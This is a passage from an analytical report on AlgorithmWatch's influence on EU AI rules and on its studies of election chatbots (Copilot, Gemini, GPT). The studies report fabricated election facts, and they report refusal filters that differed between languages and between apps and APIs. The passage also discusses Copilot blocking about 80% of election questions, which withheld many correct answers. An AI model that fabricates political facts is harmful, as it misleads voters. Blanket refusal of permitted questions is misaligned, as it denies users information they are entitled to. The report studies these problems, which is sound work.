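The coalition's joint statement asked for public authorities' high-risk AI systems to be assessed and registered, while AlgorithmWatch wanted this for every AI system an authority used. Lawmakers accepted part of the shared demand and rejected AlgorithmWatch's extension. As with the DSA proposal, AlgorithmWatch's more distinctive ideas did worse than those it shared with others.

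### The Article 6(3) filter

The Commission's proposal would have applied the high-risk duties to every system used for a purpose on the Act's list of sensitive uses. During the negotiations, lawmakers added an exception, now Article 6(3), which exempts a listed system from the high-risk rules if it "does not pose a significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider makes this judgement itself, but must document its reasoning and register the system. Authorities can ask to see the assessment. Systems that profile people always count as high-risk.

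Equinet warned in 2023 that the filter would encourage providers to play down risks they were poorly qualified to judge. It wanted to return to the Commission's approach and noted that Parliament's legal service had given a negative opinion, but lawmakers kept the filter.

The coalition attributes the filter to "heavy industry lobbying", but its round-up gives no evidence of this. Lobbying is a plausible cause because providers benefit most from the filter, but lawmakers may also have wanted to spare minor tools the full set of duties. The filter weakens AlgorithmWatch's other gains, since a deployer does not have to assess a system that its provider has declared not to be high-risk.

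### What the 2026 omnibus changed

According to A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, less than nine months before most high-risk duties were due to apply. The Commission argued that technical standards were late and that governments had been slow to set up the necessary authorities. Negotiators reached a deal in May 2026, and the amended rules took effect in July.

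The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed the main high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses on the Act's list, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The first delay also covers impact assessments, so no deployer has yet had to carry one out. Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt from most of the rules unless their design changes significantly, which gives companies a reason to launch products early. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

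In June, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, published *The AI Omnibus* (2026) with AlgorithmWatch and seven other organisations. The joint analysis called the omnibus law a rollback and urged Parliament to reject it, but Parliament approved the law the same month.

The impact assessment survived industry pressure to remove or replace it. A deployer can now refer to, or copy from, the data protection impact assessment that EU privacy law already requires. This could avoid duplicated work but also narrow the assessment. Mantelero had found that other rights usually get little attention in data protection assessments.

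The coalition had a clearer success on registration. The Commission wanted to stop requiring providers to register systems they had exempted under Article 6(3), which would have left almost no public trace of those exemptions. The law firm Freshfields confirms that this plan failed. Providers must still register, but they no longer have to publish a summary of their reasons or list the countries where they sell the system. Outsiders can therefore learn that a company has exempted its product, but not its full reasoning. The coalition says it "pushed hard" against the plan, but that does not show why negotiators dropped it.

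The omnibus also moved AI in machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules and into separate machinery law. EDRi blames industry and the German government for this. If that is right, AlgorithmWatch lost the argument in Berlin, where it has its strongest base. The Commission's guidance on what counts as high-risk will be a further test of its influence. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* says the guidance was still in draft when the omnibus appeared.

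### The nudification ban

The omnibus also added a prohibition that AlgorithmWatch wanted. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without consent. A provider breaks the rules if it designs a system for this purpose, or if such results are foreseeable and easy to reproduce and it has not taken reasonable steps to prevent them. A deployer breaks them only by using a system to make such material. People who use a tool privately are not deployers under the Act, so their conduct is left to other laws.

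AlgorithmWatch had been tracking nudification tools since 2025 and set out its position in an April 2026 policy brief, *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026). The organisation asked for a precise definition of consent and an exclusion for images of people who do not exist. It also argued that a provider with adequate safeguards should not be liable just because someone gets around them. The final law meets all three demands, and its definition of consent as "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" is close to the brief's.

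Other requests were less successful. The brief called for image, video and audio tools to obtain consent whenever they depict real people, except in art and satire. Under the omnibus, only systems intended to make intimate material are expected to have a way to collect consent. The brief also called for apps to disclose which AI models they use, but the ban does not require this.

The similarities do not show that the brief shaped the law. Parliament's and the Council's drafts already contained the ban when AlgorithmWatch published the brief, and Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann acknowledged building on wording in those drafts. At most, the brief could have influenced details in the final weeks of negotiation.

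A more likely trigger was the scandal over Grok, the chatbot on X, which produced sexualised images of real people at users' request in the winter of 2025–26. The scandal came after the Commission's proposal, which had no such ban, and before Parliament and the Council added one. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* gives the political credit to Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP and a rapporteur for the omnibus. The law's explanation refers to the spread of nudification tools in general and cites no organisation's research.

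During the negotiations, AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* called the ban "one of the few positive proposals" in the omnibus. The joint analysis that AlgorithmWatch signed in June objected to how lawmakers had added the ban. The coalition argued that using the Act's existing annual review of its prohibitions would have allowed proper consultation, especially with the people most affected. It also feared that vague wording could lead companies to remove lawful material, including consensual adult content and information on sexual health. Supporting a ban while opposing the package that contained it was consistent, but AlgorithmWatch had urged Parliament to vote down the law that brought the ban into force.

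## Research, press coverage and the limits of a small organisation

AlgorithmWatch has far less money than the companies it campaigns against, so its influence depends on research and publicity. The effect of research on a company can be easier to judge than its effect on a law, because a product can change within days of a finding and outsiders can sometimes measure the difference. AlgorithmWatch's 2024 annual report opens with such a case. On 28 August 2024, Microsoft made its chatbot Copilot refuse many more questions about elections in three German states.

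### The first study of Bing Chat

The work began with the October 2023 elections in Switzerland and the German states of Bavaria and Hesse. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, a Paris-based non-profit that investigates algorithms, put election questions to Bing Chat, which Microsoft later renamed Copilot. A third of the answers contained factual errors, such as wrong poll results and candidate names. Their *Generative AI and elections* (2023) concluded that voters could not rely on the chatbot.

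Microsoft replied that it had made significant progress on accuracy. It also pointed to a "precision" mode that ran entirely on OpenAI's best model, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft unable or unwilling to fix Bing Chat misinformation issues*. The researchers had used the "balanced" mode, so their error rate does not measure the chatbot's best performance. However, Microsoft offered both modes to the public.

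WIRED covered the study and found similar problems when it asked the chatbot about the 2024 US election. A Microsoft spokesperson told WIRED that the company was preparing its tools for that year's elections, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft's AI chatbot allegedly replies to elections questions with misinformation*.

In February 2024 the two organisations asked Microsoft and Google for data on how people used the chatbots. AlgorithmWatch called this possibly the world's first data request under the DSA.

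### The 2024 state elections

AlgorithmWatch ran a much larger test that summer with technical help from CASM Technology. Thuringia and Saxony voted on 1 September and Brandenburg on 22 September. The gap let the researchers report their first results to the companies and then check whether the answers changed before Brandenburg voted.

AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* tested chatbots with 817 prompts on 14 topics, from voting dates to candidates' positions. It repeated the prompts because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, and collected 598,717 responses between 29 July and 30 September. Many errors recurred, including wrong election dates, invented scandals and made-up names for a new party, the Bündnis Sahra Wagenknecht. The table gives the main results.

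| Model | How researchers collected answers | Inaccurate answers | Change after AlgorithmWatch reported its findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | Directly from the chatbot | About 5–10% of the questions it answered | Blocked about 80% of questions, up from about 35% |
| Google Gemini | Through an API | 45% before the first elections, 60% before the second | None |
| OpenAI GPT-3.5 | Through an API | About 30% | None |
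| OpenAI GPT-4o | Through an API | About 14% | None |

AlgorithmWatch tested Google's and OpenAI's models through APIs, which let software send questions to a model without using the chatbot. It did so because the companies' technical limits prevented it from automating the chatbots. *Chatbots are still spreading falsehoods* (Marsh, 2024) reports Google's objection that nobody could reproduce the API answers in its app or on its website, where it said Gemini blocked election questions as intended. OpenAI did not reply.

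Google's objection was largely correct. AlgorithmWatch's final study confirmed that the ordinary Gemini chatbot was "extremely effective" at blocking such questions. The error rates of 45% and 60% therefore apply to the answers a developer building on Gemini might have received, not to what most voters saw. AlgorithmWatch still asked why Google did not apply the same safeguards to the API, since other products might build on it.

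### Why Microsoft changed Copilot

AlgorithmWatch's annual report gives two accounts of the change. In his editorial, Spielkamp wrote "We forced their hand" and suggested that senior managers at Microsoft's headquarters had probably been involved. The chapter on technical research attributes the change to "more effective data sharing" with Microsoft, which it calls an exception among the companies.

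The second account fits the evidence better. Google and OpenAI faced the same study and publicity, but neither changed its models' answers. Google had less reason to act because its chatbot already refused election questions, but that reason did not apply to OpenAI. Microsoft, the only company that worked with the researchers, was also the only one to change its product.

Before the change, Microsoft told AlgorithmWatch that Copilot relied on highly ranked search results and that the company was monitoring the elections to improve its systems, so it might have tightened the safeguards before polling day anyway. AlgorithmWatch quotes no explanation from Microsoft for the change it made on 28 August.

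Microsoft had also built the blocking mechanism months earlier. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, inferred from the code of Copilot's web page that the company added a separate layer to block election questions in May 2024. Tests by Democracy Reporting International, another non-profit, support this date. On 22 and 24 May, Copilot refused every question about the European elections in some languages, including English and Portuguese (*When Misinformation Becomes Disinformation*). AI Forensics separately investigated Copilot and other chatbots with the Dutch broadcaster Nieuwsuur (*(S)elected Moderation*). Microsoft was therefore hearing similar complaints from several organisations, and AlgorithmWatch probably helped it extend an existing safeguard to German state elections.

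The annual report overstates the result as well. Spielkamp wrote that Copilot had answered nearly all of the questions about candidates before 28 August and blocked more than 80% of them afterwards. In the study, Copilot blocked about 80% of election questions as a whole. It blocked questions about parties and candidates less often, sometimes only 2% of the time, which is why AlgorithmWatch recommended better safeguards for candidates.

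Blocking has a drawback, because most of Copilot's answers contained no clear error and 93% came with links, largely to reliable sources. If the error rate of 5–10% held throughout, the extra blocking prevented two to five wrong answers for every 100 test questions and withheld more than 40 others. AlgorithmWatch accepts this because it thinks chatbots should send voters to sources written by people. Copilot's refusal message did offer a link to ordinary search results.

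Few voters may have noticed either way, since Microsoft's data showed only a few thousand queries that were probably about the elections in the four days around each vote. AlgorithmWatch could not tell whether people were deciding how to vote or looking up the results. It had little chance to ask for better data after seeing the first batch, and it described the process as difficult for both sides.

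### Press coverage

Publicity costs less than lobbying, and AlgorithmWatch gets a good deal of it. The organisation counted nearly 200 mentions of itself in print, online, radio and television in 2024. The count does not separate reports on its own findings from articles that quote its staff on other news, so it is better evidence of AlgorithmWatch's standing with journalists than of its effect on policy.

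AlgorithmWatch reaches its largest audiences through partners. The German television show *ZDF Magazin Royale* used its research on automated border surveillance and, by AlgorithmWatch's account, reached millions of viewers. The organisation's own newsletter had 8,300 subscribers at the end of the year. AlgorithmWatch also investigated how banks' automated systems can close customers' accounts, working with Agence France-Presse and several of AlgorithmWatch's reporting fellows. The results appeared in *El País* and in a podcast in three languages. AlgorithmWatch names no rule or company practice that changed after either project.

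The chatbot research had a clearer path into political debate. *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, *Tagesspiegel* and *Die Zeit* covered the data request, and a member of the Bundestag joined AlgorithmWatch's public discussion of the state-election study. When the Commission published draft guidelines on elections, The Decoder's *EU outlines possible safety guidelines for generative AI in elections* cited Bing Chat's mistakes as a bad example. The outlet drew the comparison itself, but the article brought the finding to readers who were following the new rules.

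### Official uses of the research

Spielkamp made a stronger claim in his editorial, writing that those guidelines cite AlgorithmWatch's research as an example of AI-related risks that companies must address. The guidelines advise very large platforms and search engines on reducing risks to elections under the DSA.

The final guidelines do not support this claim. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) do not mention AlgorithmWatch in the text or footnotes, either in the version approved in March or in the one later published in the EU's Official Journal. The March version has an empty footnote mark in a passage on AI-generated content. An earlier draft may have cited the study there, which would explain the claim.

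The guidelines do warn that AI systems can fabricate information and mislead voters, as the Bing Chat study found. They recommend that companies draw on reliable sources, test their systems before elections and tell users about possible errors. Because these are only recommendations on how to meet a binding duty, even citing the study would have illustrated a risk without creating a new rule.

AlgorithmWatch also responded to the consultation on the draft, which attracted 77 replies. It had mixed success:

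- It wanted chatbots to answer election questions only with ranked links, as a search engine does. The final text allows them to summarise, and asks them to indicate their sources where possible.
- It advised against general instructions to use watermarks or "inoculation", which means warning people about manipulation techniques in advance. The Commission recommended both.
- It asked for reliable ways to automate tests of chatbots and for data on how many people ask about particular topics. The guidelines encourage companies to give researchers special tools and free data, but do not specify usage figures.

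Other non-profits had more visible success. Under the guidelines, companies should draw on the election programme of the Integrity Institute, a US-based group of specialists in online platforms, and on recommendations from the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the European Partnership for Democracy. The Integrity Institute spent more than a year on its advice, and over 30 members contributed. Its work directly supported a recommendation in the guidelines, and AlgorithmWatch cannot show that its own work did the same.

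AlgorithmWatch also says in its annual report that the Bundestag's digital committee discussed its DSA data request at a hearing. It says the European Banking Authority, an EU regulator, referred to a report by one of its fellows on how Turkish political refugees in Europe lose access to financial services. The annual report does not name the regulator's document or describe any decision by the committee. Both examples suggest that officials knew of the work, but neither shows that it influenced a rule.

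### The limits of a small budget

The chatbot study also shows that companies control the conditions under which outsiders can test their products, a problem that money alone would not solve. Google, for example, prevented automated testing of its chatbot and then dismissed the API results. In the Instagram dispute, a larger organisation could have defended itself in court, but it would still have needed Facebook's data to settle the argument.

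This kind of research is expensive even when a company cooperates. Stanusch and colleagues explain that large tests need software that is built for each chatbot and run repeatedly under the same settings. AlgorithmWatch called its own work "challenging and resource-intensive" because the models failed in different ways and no single method worked for all of them. In 2025 the same research team also planned to work on credit scoring and nudification apps.

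Monitoring a law after its adoption adds to AlgorithmWatch's workload. In its response on the election guidelines, the organisation warned that platforms could overstretch civil society groups with duplicate requests for advice. Under the final guidelines, each company should build regular contacts with such groups, but there is no arrangement to prevent duplication. AlgorithmWatch also found serious problems in Meta's dashboard for the 2024 European elections and reported them to the Commission, so it was doing unpaid work for a regulator while campaigning for better rules.

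The AI Act makes similar demands. European standards bodies are turning its general requirements into technical standards, which takes expert committees years. A large company can assign engineers to this work, but one full-time post would take up almost 4% of AlgorithmWatch's staff. Project grants make such a commitment even harder.

Critics of corporate lobbying, such as LobbyControl, make this case about NGOs in general. Criticism of AlgorithmWatch itself comes from the companies it has investigated and concerns the quality of its research.

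### The argument that such groups have too much say

By contrast, Alexander Peukert, a law professor at Goethe University Frankfurt, argued that the draft election guidelines would give private groups a role in moderating lawful political speech without the public knowing who they were. In Verfassungsblog's *Risky Recommendations* (2024), he proposed that platforms publish the names and funding sources of the groups they work with, and that these groups should, as a rule, receive no more than a third of their annual funding from public sources.

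Peukert's longer submission, *Response to the Public Consultation* (2024), names the European Partnership for Democracy and the European Digital Media Observatory as bodies that depend entirely or mainly on public money. It does not name AlgorithmWatch. AlgorithmWatch's largest funder, a German ministry, supplied about 21% of its income in 2025, which is below Peukert's limit, although smaller public grants could raise the total. AlgorithmWatch also lists its main funders in the lobby register, which meets part of his demand for transparency.

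The Copilot case is still close to what worries him. A private group gave its findings to a company, and days before an election the company changed what voters could ask. AlgorithmWatch published its results and methods, which partly answers the concern about secrecy, but the public learned of the change only afterwards. The Integrity Institute's Sean Wang replied to Peukert's article that the guidelines gave groups like his no power to moderate content. That is also true of AlgorithmWatch, since Microsoft made the decision.

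Shared funding is another reason to look closely at the evidence. Stiftung Mercator supports AlgorithmWatch, the Integrity Institute and the Democracy Reporting International project that tests chatbots, so three apparently independent participants in this debate partly depend on one foundation's priorities. This does not make their results wrong, and the groups used different questions and dates.

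### Where the two sides disagree

Defenders of small organisations argue that coalitions can pool scarce skills, and the chatbot research supports them. AI Forensics collaborated on the first study, and CASM Technology helped to automate the second. *A Dataset to Assess Microsoft Copilot Answers*, by Kerby, Bouchaud and colleagues, turned the 2023 material into a resource for other researchers. Stanusch and colleagues later tested three chatbots in ten languages around the European and US elections of 2024, which AlgorithmWatch could hardly have done alone. Coalitions help less with the shortage of time, because each partner still has to find staff for every consultation and committee.

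The claim that evidence can win access also has some support. AlgorithmWatch presented its work twice at the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, the Commission's research body for platform algorithms, and testified before the Bundestag on facial recognition. Microsoft shared data with it, but OpenAI ignored its questions and X rejected its request for data on nudification tools, so good research won access mainly where the other side was willing to talk. Critics of corporate lobbying would add that large companies can get meetings without producing a study.

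The sides differ most over whether such gains last. Stanusch and colleagues found major inconsistencies between languages in how chatbots blocked election questions, so an improvement in German did not guarantee one elsewhere. Weinmann and Allen later reported in *Inconsistent and Unreliable* that chatbots were still giving inaccurate information about German elections. Companies can also quietly loosen voluntary safeguards.

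A binding legal duty would make that harder, but its scope is disputed. Peukert argued in 2024 that the DSA does not cover chatbots such as Copilot, because they generate new text instead of finding existing pages. The Commission disagreed in its guidelines and asked very large services to reduce the risks of creating AI content as well as spreading it. If Peukert is right, AlgorithmWatch had no right under the DSA to the chatbot data it requested, and Microsoft cooperated voluntarily.
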